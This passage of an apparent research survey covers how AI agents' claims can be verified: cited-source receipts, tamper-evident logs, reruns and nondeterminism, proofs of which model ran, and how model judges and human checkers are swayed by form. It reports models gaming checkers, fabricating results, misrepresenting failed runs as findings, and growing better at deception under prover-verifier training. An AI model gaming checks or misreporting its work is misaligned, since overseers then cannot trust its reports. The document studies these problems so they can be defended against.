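A hash of a web page can show that the page has changed, but it can't recover the old text. In tests by Hu and colleagues with changing documents, the verifier rejected 189 of 190 outdated versions. But to check whether an old version supported a claim, someone has to read it, so a copy must have been kept.

Copyright may prevent people from sharing that copy. When a licence forbids redistribution, Hu and colleagues release only the document's identifier and hash, along with a program that rebuilds the collection from a lawful copy. This works well for a published dataset that stays available, but badly for a news page that has since been edited, because the agent's operator may have the only copy of the earlier text. If an archive also saved the page, the hash can confirm that the text is the same. However, a changed advertisement will produce a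 different hash unless the software hashes only the article.

Storing only the cited passage reduces the risk. Hu and colleagues recommend keeping no more of a source than the audit needs, which helps with both copyright and privacy. But Singha Roy and colleagues found in their audit of smoothed claims that the conditions an agent left out often appear elsewhere in the documents, where a later checker who has only the cited sentence can't find them. For claims that summarise research, keeping the whole document under restricted access seems a better compromise.

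Agents' logs raise similar problems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a full audit trail may contain medical, legal or financial details about people who had nothing to do with the task. Showing the trail to an auditor could break the rules that the audit is meant to enforce. European data-protection law requires organisations to minimise the personal data they keep, but it does not specify how little would be enough to hold an autonomous agent to account. Neither does the American law on health records or the payment-card industry's security standard.

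Designers can keep sensitive material apart from the public record. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) recommends putting references and hashes in the permanent log and storing the contents separately, encrypted. An organisation can then delete the contents when it has to without damaging the log.

An ordinary hash doesn't hide a value that is easy to guess. If a buyer's spending limit is a whole number of dollars up to 1,000, anyone can hash all the possibilities and see which matches. *ClaimReceipt* prevents this by mixing each value with a secret random number before hashing. An auditor who receives both the value and the random number can confirm the hash, but the public can't use the hash to find the value.

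This protection limits who can repeat the check. The public can confirm that all 30 sales are present, but only the auditor can work out how much each buyer gained. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about data without revealing the data, might eventually let the public check more. *Proof-of-Retention* (2026) proposes a related approach for the simpler question of whether an organisation still has the data it agreed to keep. Even if an auditor can confirm this without seeing the data, someone still has to read a source to judge whether it supports a claim.

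### The cost of keeping records

Storing and checking the records takes little space and time. A receipt from Hu and colleagues adds 1.9 kilobytes to a log of about 11 kilobytes, raising storage by 17%. Replaying the check on stored files takes 1.3 milliseconds, while running the agent again takes 16.9 seconds, about 13,000 times as long. In the hotel experiment, recording added 0.021% to the time the models needed and used 9.9 kilobytes of storage per sale.

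The recording also had almost no effect on what the agent did. In paired runs with and without receipts, the final answers were identical 99.9% of the time.

These figures exclude the stored documents and the work of judging support, which use the most resources and which Hu and colleagues count separately. Their language-model judge took 0.73 seconds for each claim-passage pair. Paying an expert to spend ten minutes on a sentence costs far more than the computing needed to check every hash in the report.

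### How this compares with the W3C standard

*PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium standard, provides a common vocabulary for software that tracks where data came from. It describes how people and programs produce things, using three basic types: entities, such as files and scores; activities, such as running a script; and agents, the people, organisations or programs responsible. A PROV record for the 58.1 on MATH could show that an evaluation run used a model and a test set and generated that score.

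PROV can also record that one entity derives from another, but it doesn't specify how to establish this. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint and produced a painting, yet the painting doesn't derive from that paint. Similarly, a log can show that an agent opened a paper and then wrote an answer without showing that the answer came from the paper.

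*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents' evidence and actions, sets out nine relations that a record of them needs. Only support and contradiction have no counterpart in the PROV standard, because they compare what two things say, while PROV describes how things came about. The survey also recommends labelling each link to show whether it was recorded by the software, judged afterwards, or declared by the agent. These labels are valuable because a graph may otherwise show a logged tool call and the agent's own citation as equally reliable links.

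Extensions of the standard cover some of what agents do. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds prompts, model calls and responses. Its example is a metal 3D printer whose AI agent chooses settings for each layer, partly based on its earlier choices. If a part comes out badly, an engineer could follow the record back to the prompt and sensor data behind the first bad choice. The demonstration was preliminary, and the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation wasn't finished.

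PROV and claim receipts can be used together. PROV gives different systems a shared way to describe what happened, and a receipt adds the claim's exact position, the wording of the source and the hashes that reveal later changes.

### Who should keep the record?

All these methods assume that the recording software wrote down what really happened. This assumption is weakest when the company running the agent also keeps the log and has a stake in what it contains. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes this point about Amazon's cloud logs, whose integrity checks rely on Amazon and so can't settle a dispute to which Amazon is a party.

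A signature by the agent's own system doesn't prove that a record is accurate. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) points out that an operator could swap the model for a cheaper one or turn off a safety filter, and the signed record would still look valid. Wang and colleagues found no reports of signing or other protection against later changes in the logging and provenance systems they reviewed, so readers have to trust whoever holds the records.

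One improvement is to separate the recorder from the agent. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, relies on an honest signer that runs under a different user account, on a different computer or in a different organisation. Using a different organisation gives outsiders the most protection. A separate account on the company's own computer may stop a misbehaving agent from forging records, but it does little to stop the company from forging them.

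*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving a request should sign the record. If an agent asks an airline to book a flight, the airline's system signs a receipt for the request, and neither the agent nor its operator can forge that signature. Such receipts are probably the best available evidence for actions that involve another organisation. They don't help with the 58.1, because the agent ran the evaluation script on its operator's own computers and no outside service was involved. For that result, an outsider has to trust the operator's recorder or rerun the evaluation.

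Better recording can't remove some limits. The person presenting the records chooses which ones to disclose, so genuine receipts can't prove that nothing else happened. Committing in advance to a list of events to record helps only with those events. A record of everything an agent read and wrote doesn't show which parts influenced its answer, and an accurate copy of a paper preserves any mistakes in it.

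Records also describe the past. *PCM* can prove that a call happened, but a later event may have undone the call's effect. An airline's signed receipt can show that an agent booked a flight on Monday, but to find out on Friday whether the seat is still reserved, a traveller has to ask the airline again.

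## What does running the model again show?

Finding out whether an agent would do the same thing again requires rerunning it, because stored records only describe a past run. A live rerun also runs the tools again, while a rerun with frozen responses gives the agent the tools' original outputs. The table compares both with a replay, which only repeats the checks on the stored records.

| Operation | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
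|---|---|---|
| Replay | The records are consistent with one another and with the claims | Whether the model would give the same answer again |
| Rerun with frozen tool responses | How much the model's behaviour varies when the evidence stays the same | Whether the tool responses were right |
| Live rerun | Whether the whole system gives the same result today | Whether the model or the tools caused any difference |

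A replay can confirm that the log contains both scores behind the reported gain of 5.8 points. A rerun with frozen responses gives the model the same scores and tests whether it again writes that the method improved the score. A live rerun evaluates the method again. If this produces a different score, such as 57.2, the agent may have chosen different settings, or somebody may have changed the test set.

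A rerun cannot show that the first run took place. If the agent invented the 58.1 and a live rerun happens to produce 58.1, the number is right, but the agent's claim to have measured it is still false.

Papers use these words differently. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) calls any repeated execution a replay, so readers have to check whether the model generated anything new in a paper's "replay".

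### When the agent asks something new

Frozen responses work only while the agent makes the same requests as before. In an example from *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 handled the same data problem three times and searched a history of earlier fixes each time. In one run its search term matched nothing, while the term it used in the other two returned a record of 50 similar cases. A recording of the run that found nothing would contain no response to the other search.

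Khatchadourian asks experimenters to state a rule for tool calls in the rerun that match no recorded call. The software can stop the rerun and report where it diverged, which is accurate but leaves no final answer to compare. It can make a live call and label it, but the rerun then mixes old data with new. Returning an error adds no new data, but it introduces a failure that the original run didn't have, and some models invent results after a failed call.

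The best solution is usually to save a copy of the whole environment rather than a list of responses. With a copy of the database, the tool can answer any query as it would have on the day of the original run. This is practical for a company's records but not for the web. Returning the most similar stored response is the option to avoid, because the agent would get the answer to a different query with no indication of the mismatch.

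Identical requests can return different results, such as when an agent checks a bank balance before and after a payment. The software therefore has to track the order of the calls. If the tools can change data, it must also reset the data before each rerun.

### Storing every response under a hash

Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, describes ActiveGraph, a system that builds replay into the agent's software. It works as follows:

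1. Before each call to a model, the software hashes the full request, including the instructions, the messages, the model's name and the tool definitions.
2. It sends the request and stores the response in the log under that hash. For a tool call, it uses the tool's name and a hash of the inputs.
3. During a replay, the software runs its own code again. Whenever the code makes a request whose hash is in the log, it gets the stored response, and the model generates nothing.

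In permissive mode, a request with no matching hash goes to the live model, which is useful for testing a change. If a developer alters a setting at step 150 of a 200-step run, the earlier steps come from the log and only the later ones call the live model. In strict mode, the software compares every new event with the recorded one and raises an error at the first difference.

A strict replay reads the model's answers from the log instead of running the model again. A successful one is therefore "a proof that the run is reproducible", as Nakajima calls it, only in a narrow sense. If a model answers a question correctly one time in ten and the log contains a correct answer, the replay will pass every time. It would also pass if somebody replaced the stored answer with an invented one and changed all the later events to match.

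A pass does show that the log is consistent and that the surrounding code turns the same responses into the same events. The check can reveal faults, such as code whose behaviour depends on the time of day. Nakajima states the same limit elsewhere in the paper, writing that determinism here never means that running the agent is reproducible.

The paper's demonstration has the same limit. Two runs of a research task on three companies produced identical logs of 671 events, including 103 model calls. But both runs took the model's responses from recorded files, so the matching logs are evidence about the software and not about the model.

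### Why the same prompt can give different text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position it computes a score for every possible token. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice, and at temperature zero the model always takes the token with the highest score. The same prompt should then give the same text, but in practice it often doesn't.

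The cause is rounding, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained in September 2025. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 because rounding drops the 0.1 from the first sum, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the graphics processor divides up its sums according to the size of the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four numbers. When a request runs alone, two parts of the processor split the sum and compute (a + b) + (c + d). When it runs with three others, one part computes the whole sum as ((a + b) + c) + d. The results can differ in their last digits, so the number of other people using the service can change the scores.

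Users see variation because they can't control which other requests the server processes in the same batch. Thinking Machines showed that a server gives the same results when it receives exactly the same batch of requests. The main cause is therefore not that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, though many people believe it is.

The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two have nearly equal scores. Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so different wording doesn't always mean different substance.

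Once one token changes, the rest of the text usually changes too, because the model builds on what it has already written. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in their tests for *LLM-42* that two runs of the same request often matched for hundreds of tokens but had almost nothing in common after the first difference. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the problem is especially severe in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought and affect accuracy.

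### What repeatable text costs

Thinking Machines fixed the problem by making the processor add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical, but the fix made processing slower. A test with 1,000 requests to a smaller model took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the fix, and 42 seconds after some improvements.

This approach can also slow down people who don't need repeatable text. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together and produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the requests required repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and the rate fell to about 415. Their alternative generates text the fast way, rechecks it in groups of fixed size, and goes back to the last matching token if it finds a difference. For more than half of requests, it never had to go back.

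Zhao and colleagues instead pad every batch to the same size with dummy entries while the model is writing. In one test, a single step took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with a fixed order of addition, and 32.6 with their method.

A "deterministic" setting may still not give identical results. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models. It compared the models' raw scores bit by bit while varying the batch, how the server split up the prompt, and its use of stored results. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations matched every time. On Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every kind of test. A mismatch in the last digit often leaves the text unchanged, so these results don't show how often users would notice a difference.

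Qin and colleagues then built their own system, which passed all 5,488 of their comparisons on seven models. Its guarantee, like Zhao and colleagues', holds only for a fixed model, software and hardware. A customer of a commercial service usually can't hold any of these fixed. Repeatable output can also be wrong. Qin and colleagues point out that a system that always returned the same meaningless token would fit their definition of deterministic.

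### Do financial agents repeat their decisions?

For an agent, small changes in text can lead to different tool calls and different evidence. Khatchadourian studied this with the Determinism-Faithfulness Assurance Harness (DFAH), a method for comparing repeated runs. The study covers 2,957 recorded runs of two invented tasks with 50 cases each. In one, the agent reviews a suspicious transaction and decides whether to escalate, dismiss or investigate it. In the other, it fixes, escalates or quarantines faulty financial data.

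The table shows the share of cases in which every run agreed, for four of the 12 combinations of model and task.

| Model and task | Runs per case | Same decision | Same set of tools | Same sequence of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, faulty data | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, transactions | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, transactions | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, transactions | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

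On faulty data, Sonnet 4 usually reached the same decision through different sequences of tool calls. In three transaction cases, GPT-OSS used the same tools in the same order every time but didn't always reach the same decision. So consistency in decisions and consistency in tool use need to be measured separately.

Some of Sonnet 4's variation is due to chance, because the researcher's software never sent the intended temperature of zero and the model ran at the provider's default. The agreement on decisions may also be partly artificial. If the software couldn't find a decision in the agent's answer, it recorded a default label, and the logs don't show when this happened. In one case, about a trade with a negative price, all three runs of Sonnet 4 were labelled "quarantine", although only the first recorded a call to escalate the problem to a person. "Quarantine" was the default label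 for that task, so nobody can tell whether the model chose it each time.

The number of runs matters too. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and each run is independent. The chance that all k runs agree is

0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ

which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. The model is equally consistent in both cases, but eight runs give it more chances to differ. Sonnet 4's 84% over three runs and GPT-OSS's 86% over eight are therefore further apart than they look. If Sonnet 4 always chose between two labels and every case were equally uncertain, its 84% would fall to about 63% over eight runs. If the uncertain cases were coin flips and all the others never varied, it would fall only to about 79%.

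In July 2026, Khatchadourian ran a similar test on GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, this time recording the tools' inputs and results. Each case was scored by the share of its runs that matched the most common outcome. The average score was 94% to 95% for decisions, 67% to 69% for the sequence of tools, and 45% to 52% when the inputs and results also had to match. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because a case where two of three runs agree scores 67% here and zero in the earlier study.

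Many differences between runs may be harmless. For example, agents had to give a reason when they escalated a case, and any change in the wording of that reason counted as a different input. But an agent that looks up different evidence and happens to reach the same decision may reach a different one when the evidence matters more.

Records can also agree with each other when they are incomplete. In a separate test with 48 runs, Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from every record, and the records still agreed perfectly. An agent would look just as consistent if the recorder always missed the same call.

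If an agent reaches incompatible conclusions from the same evidence, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is often less informative, because the agent may have made the same mistake in every run. Reruns can therefore help find cases that a person should examine, but they are a poor way to confirm that an answer is right.

### Proving which model wrote the text

A rerun is informative only if it uses the same model as the original run, but a customer can't see which model a provider is running. The provider might save money by substituting a smaller model or by storing the model's numbers less precisely. Several methods let an outsider check for such changes.

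Zero-knowledge proofs offer one way to do this without revealing the model. As *NanoZK* (2026) describes it, the provider first publishes a commitment, a string that fixes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). An auditor sends a prompt, receives an answer with a proof, and checks the proof against the commitment. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) produced such proofs for models with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, and checking one took one to three seconds. *Sable* (2026) needs 40 to 64 times less proving time per parameter and token, though some of the reduction comes from faster hardware and its proofs don't yet hide the weights.

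Fingerprints take much less computation, but the checker needs the model's weights. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider records the largest values in the model's last layer for every 32 tokens and compresses them into a 258-byte fingerprint. The checker runs the finished text through the same model in a single pass and compares the values. Rounding changes large values little, so an honest provider passes even on different hardware. In tests on three models, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms.

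However, *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider could write any text, run it through the model afterwards, and submit a perfect fingerprint. The fingerprint shows that the model processed the text, not that it chose the words. *DiFR* checks the choice of words by having the provider and the checker use the same random seed, which makes each token predictable. More than 98% of tokens then match, and a few hundred tokens are enough to detect a model running at much lower precision.

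*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) goes further and proves that a response is consistent with a committed model, its hidden instructions and its rule for choosing tokens. To save work, the system checks only a sample of the computation. With the default settings, it can accept a response in which the provider replaced just under half the tokens. Song chose these settings to catch providers that substitute a cheaper model. The settings give little protection against someone who changes a single number in an answer, such as 52.3 to 58.1.

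Even a perfect proof of this kind doesn't show whether a claim is true. Suppose a model writes that it ran an evaluation and got 58.1, but never called the script. The proof will still pass, because the model did write that sentence, and writing a false sentence involves the same kind of computation as writing a true one. Song lists the truth of tool outputs among the things the system doesn't try to prove.

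A proof could still be useful alongside a signed tool receipt, because it could show that the model received the tool's output before answering.

### When a model is withdrawn

Providers eventually replace their models and stop offering the old ones, so customers can no longer rerun agents that depended on them. The provider can rerun such an agent only if it kept the old model's weights and software that can still run them. Rerunning the agent with the replacement model tests whether the new model reaches the same answer, and a different answer doesn't show that the old record was wrong.

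Replay still works after a model is withdrawn because it uses stored records instead of calling the model. Khatchadourian supplies a script that recalculates the DFAH results this way. ActiveGraph could likewise replay an old run from its log, but a developer who changed an instruction would need a new response, which the withdrawn model can't give.

Anyone who kept the answer, the proof and the commitment can also check the proof after the model's weights are gone, as long as someone made it while the weights were available. Checking a fingerprint requires a copy of the weights, as does making a new proof about an old answer.

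Open models avoid most of these problems because anyone can keep a copy. The copy has to be exact, and a hash of the weights file identifies it. Khatchadourian warns that a local model's short name doesn't identify a fixed set of weights.

Researchers have to collect evidence of how often a model's answers change between runs while the model is still available. If nobody can run Claude Sonnet 4 any more, a reader can still confirm from stored records that its three runs agreed on 84% of the faulty-data cases, but can't run it five more times to see whether the answers would still agree.

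## Can a checker tell a sound argument from a persuasive one?

Even with stored records and reruns, somebody must still judge whether the evidence supports the argument, and good writing can sway that judgement. In human writing, citations, numbered steps and hedges are signs of careful work because people rarely produce them without it. A language model can produce them without that work because it has learned from millions of carefully written texts.

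In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), several models took a written exam for candidates for Poland's National Board of Appeal, with access to many past rulings. The examining committee found the models' style and language exceptionally good, but none of them wrote a judgment that was consistent, logically sound and grounded in the right legal provisions.

Training sometimes directly rewards features that make an argument look sound. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives a model one reward if all its statute citations are correctly formatted, and another if a second model finds its tone formal, neutral and objective. Neither reward depends on whether the cited statutes apply to the case.

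### Form and evidence

| Sign in the text | What readers take it to mean | Where a checker has to look |
|---|---|---|
| A citation | The source supports the claim | The source |
| A precise number | Somebody measured it | The log or data |
| "I verified this" | The model ran a check | The tool trace |
| A hedge | The evidence leaves some doubt | All the relevant evidence |
| Numbered steps | Each step follows from earlier ones | The steps, and whatever supports their premises |

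Numbered steps differ from the other signs because a reader can often judge from the text alone whether one step follows from another. But a valid argument can start from a false premise, and the reader usually has to check the premise elsewhere.

Someone who looks only at the text must also give a report the same verdict whether or not the log contains its numbers.

### Scoring an argument by its parts

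The philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided arguments into six parts. The table applies them to the reported gain of 5.8 points on MATH.

| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The method improves on the baseline |
| Data | The method scores 58.1 and the baseline 52.3 |
| Warrant | A higher score on the same questions shows an improvement |
| Backing | MATH is an established test of mathematical ability |
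| Qualifier | "Probably" |
| Rebuttal | Unless the two systems answered different questions |

Writing an argument out this way can help a person, because the warrant and the rebuttal both point to the flaw in this example. *TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) turns Toulmin's model into an automatic score for reasoning traces. (It is unrelated to the record-keeping scheme of the same name.) The method works as follows:

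1. A program splits the trace into sentences.
2. A small classifier labels each sentence with any of Toulmin's six parts, or with "monitoring" for self-checks such as "Wait, I need to be more careful", or "evaluation" for judging a result.
3. Each sentence scores between 0 and 1 for how closely its labels match an approved combination. A plain claim scores 1, a claim with a qualifier scores 0.5, and monitoring or a qualifier alone scores 0. The average is V.
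4. The program counts good and bad moves between neighbouring sentences. Going from a warrant to a claim is good, while going from monitoring to a qualifier is bad.

The final score is

0.7 × V + 0.3 × C, where C = ½ × ((good moves − bad moves) / all moves + 1)

The first of two invented traces about the 5.8 points reads: "MATH is an established test of mathematical ability. The method is therefore better than the baseline. This conclusion is sound." If the classifier labels these sentences as backing, claim and evaluation, the trace scores a perfect 1. The second reads: "The method is better than the baseline. Wait, did both systems answer the same questions? I'm not sure." This doubt would have exposed the flaw, but it lowers the score. With the labels claim, monitoring and qualifier, V is 0.33, C is 0.25 and the trace scores 0.31.

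Kim and Yang acknowledge that their method assesses structure rather than facts, so fluent reasoning from a wrong premise can score highly. They argue that structure still predicts correctness. Across 26,320 traces from seven models on 39 benchmarks, their scores had a linear correlation of 0.74 with accuracy, compared with −0.15 for trace length.

That is a strong correlation, but it is based on 273 averages, one for each model on each benchmark, so it doesn't show how well the score picks out individual right answers. The difficulty of the questions could also explain much of the correlation. On easy benchmarks, models are usually right and may hesitate less, which raises their scores. Comparing models on the same questions removes this effect. On the AIME competition problems, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical scores of 0.581 and 0.582, but R1 got 92% of the problems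 right and Sonnet 32%.

The researchers also chose the lists of good and bad moves by trying every combination and keeping the one that correlated best with accuracy. If they measured that correlation on the same results they used to choose the lists, it would probably be lower on new benchmarks.

### When the score becomes a training reward

Kim and Yang then trained a small model to score well on their measure of structure. When that score was the only reward, the model's reasoning shrank to a single claim with minimal evidence and no hedges. When they also rewarded length, the model wrote well-structured reasoning that was factually irrelevant. Good structure therefore stopped being a sign of correctness once training rewarded it.

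Adding a reward for correct answers prevented this. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model's accuracy started at 74.8%. It reached 77.9% with rewards for accuracy and length, and 84.7% when the researchers added the structure score. Rewarding good structure may therefore help a model learn, as long as something else keeps its answers correct. The accuracy reward relied on an answer key, though, and Kim and Yang designed the structure score for open-ended questions that don't have one.

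### What sways model judges

Developers often use language models to grade answers. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) lists findings that these judges are biased towards longer answers, more eloquent answers and answers from their own model family.

Some of these biases have weakened. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), the order of two answers hardly affected any of the five judges tested. Formatting mattered much more than order or length. When two answers had the same content, four of the judges strongly preferred the one with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. On a sample of 30 pairs, four judges chose the formatted answer 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators.

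Judges also respond to citations they can't check. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), a more diverse set of citations raised an answer's win rate by 5 to 8 percentage points with four model judges, none of which could open the sources. People had the same preference, but it was weaker. The preference can be reasonable, since better research may draw on more varied sources, but a model that invented its references would get the same benefit.

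These studies measure preferences, and a judge that prefers answers with headings could still reject an unsupported claim. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) comes closer to testing what a judge will accept. It kept an image, a question and an answer fixed and changed only the explanation. An ordinary plausible explanation shifted the judges' verdicts about as much as one deliberately written to persuade them.

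A model acting as a judge may have the most trouble assessing its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for employees on any task, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability didn't reduce this bias and could make it worse.

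Self-preference could have two causes. A model may favor text in its own style, in which case a judge from another model family would help. Or it may miss a mistake for the same reason it made the mistake, and a judge with similar training might miss it too.

### What a claim-and-evidence display did for people

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people judge a model's writing better when they can see the evidence behind each claim. Its interface splits an answer into claims, matches them with claims and evidence from the source papers, and lists relevant claims that the answer left out.

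Twenty-six researchers at NASA each edited two drafts of about 300 words written by a model. One draft compared four papers about Mars missions, and the other defended one of the papers against likely criticism. Each researcher used PaperTrail for one draft and ordinary links to source passages for the other, and the order varied.

| Measure | Ordinary links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
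| Reliance (1 means no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust and usability fell by more than chance would easily explain. Reliance and confidence didn't change measurably, so people kept about as much of the model's text even though they trusted it less. More than half of the participants mentioned time pressure. The instructions suggested 20 minutes for each draft, and the software was slow. One participant reported relying on the model more because they had so little time to check it.

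The study doesn't show whether PaperTrail helped anyone tell good claims from bad ones. It measured reliance by how many words people changed, so someone who corrected one crucial number would look almost as reliant as someone who corrected nothing. Lower trust isn't necessarily an improvement either, because trust might have fallen as much if both drafts had been fully supported. A stronger test would plant known errors in the drafts and count how many of them people removed.

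Spotting persuasion by style alone is also difficult. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 were better at leading people to wrong answers than human persuaders with a financial incentive. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that models defending a false answer more often acknowledged the other person's view, while models defending a true one used more mathematics and general principles. However, a model could learn to imitate those habits. False statements were a better clue, since persuaders made misleading statements without also making false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations.

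### When the audited system writes the audit material

Qian and Ge argue that an AI system under review is like a company whose accounts are less trustworthy because it also designs the audit. The system writes the claims, citations and explanations that its checkers use, and training can then shape this material to pass the check.

Suppose half of a model's reports are well supported. A checker passes 90% of the supported reports and 30% of the unsupported ones, so it passes 60% of all reports, and a quarter of those it passes are unsupported. Developers then train the model to pass the checker, and it learns to write unsupported reports so that 60% of them pass. The overall pass rate rises to 75% although the research hasn't improved, and 40% of the passed reports are now unsupported.

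This can happen without intent to deceive, because training reinforces whatever the checker rewards. Qian and Ge distinguish it from deliberate fabrication and accidents. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes what looks like an accident. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about those models. The failures were real and would have been in the log, so a checker that only compared the report with the log would have passed the report.

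Qian and Ge don't measure how often optimisation causes such failures, but other researchers have found related effects. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback could make a model's wrong answers more convincing to people. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), similar training raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. The training also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements in a test where the model described products.

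*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding a model only for changing people's beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication. Some fabrications came from deception and others from hallucination. The researchers then combined guidance on acceptable strategies, a better starting model and a reward that also depended on how the model persuaded people. This improved both the model's behaviour and its persuasiveness.

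### Training models to be checkable

One approach is to reward answers that a checker can verify and to train the checker against attempts to fool it. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics, in a setup called a prover-verifier game. A small model, the verifier, learned to judge solutions by a larger model, the prover. The prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in some rounds and wrong ones in others. The verifier then learned from both kinds of solution.

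As training went on, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at spotting the deceptive prover's errors. The method can therefore make honest work easier to check, but it also produces better deception. Training also requires knowing which solutions are correct, so the method is harder to apply to research reports. Qian and Ge suggest rewarding a model when an outsider can run a targeted check on its most important claims.

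*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) addresses how many checks are enough. A reviewer who keeps checking until the results look good will accept too many bad reports, because ordinary statistical tests assume the number of checks was fixed in advance. The paper uses sequential tests that remain valid no matter when the reviewer stops.

In a simple version, each spot check passes 95% of the time if a report is sound and 50% if it isn't. The reviewer starts with a score of 1, multiplying it by 0.95/0.50 = 1.9 after each pass and by 0.05/0.50 = 0.1 after each failure. If the reviewer accepts the report only when the score reaches 20, an unsound report has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever being accepted. Five passes in a row would be enough, since 1.9⁵ is about 24.8. But the guarantee depends on those percentages, so it no longer holds if a model learns which spots reviewers choose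 and gets unsound reports through 90% of the checks.

### Planted flaws and independent evidence

Testing a checker on reports with planted flaws shows how often it misses problems, and testing it on sound reports shows how often it raises false alarms. Qian and Ge recommend doing both. They also recommend including naturally occurring errors, because planted flaws may be too obvious. Sauron caught 97% of planted faults but far fewer of the real errors in TRAIL, which is consistent with that concern.

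*Beyond fabrication* (2026) applies a similar idea to numbers in papers written by AI agents. A program tries to match each number to an entry in the experiment's records, and decoy values test whether the program would certify a wrong number as readily as the right one. The researchers also tried Claude Opus 5.5 as a checker on 129 real claims, 94 of which could be traced to the records. Opus certified 102 claims, 91 of them correctly.

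That gives a precision of 89%. But if all 11 mistakes were among the 35 claims with no traceable source, Opus accepted 31% of the claims it should have refused. Precision is still high because most of the claims were traceable. The same checker would have much lower precision on a set of mostly untraceable claims.

A checker can also gather its own evidence instead of relying on the agent's account. Sauron opens the cited records and can also repeat some of the agent's read-only requests and use the new responses. Sanayei and colleagues let a mechanical check confirm a claim only if the claim states exactly the fact tested. For example, a check that a file exists can't confirm that its contents are correct.

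*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a way to test reasoning without judging how it reads. The method turns a reasoning trace into a program, changes the question, and checks whether the program's answer matches the model's answer to the new question. The two answers matched for 54.5% of 268 correct traces and 16.4% of 579 wrong ones. About 61% of the traces with matching answers were correct, compared with 32% of all traces. A mismatch is much weaker evidence, because the model answered only 28.6% of the changed questions correctly. The method therefore raises confidence in a trace after a match but does not lower it after a mismatch.

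Models can learn to game any fixed check. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) suggests sometimes varying the evaluation methods, so that models gain less from learning any one of them. It also describes a tool that would highlight misleading rhetoric and misrepresented citations as people read, and would cost at least one dollar per hour of reading. The PaperTrail results suggest such a tool might make readers more suspicious without changing what they do.

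### Sound judgement that resists explanation

All these methods favour arguments that somebody can write down. In *limits to legibility* (2022), Jan Kulveit objects that some of the best judgement can't be written down. He was replying to *epistemic legibility* (2022), which argues that claims should be easy to check so that when a claim is wrong, readers can at least find out why.

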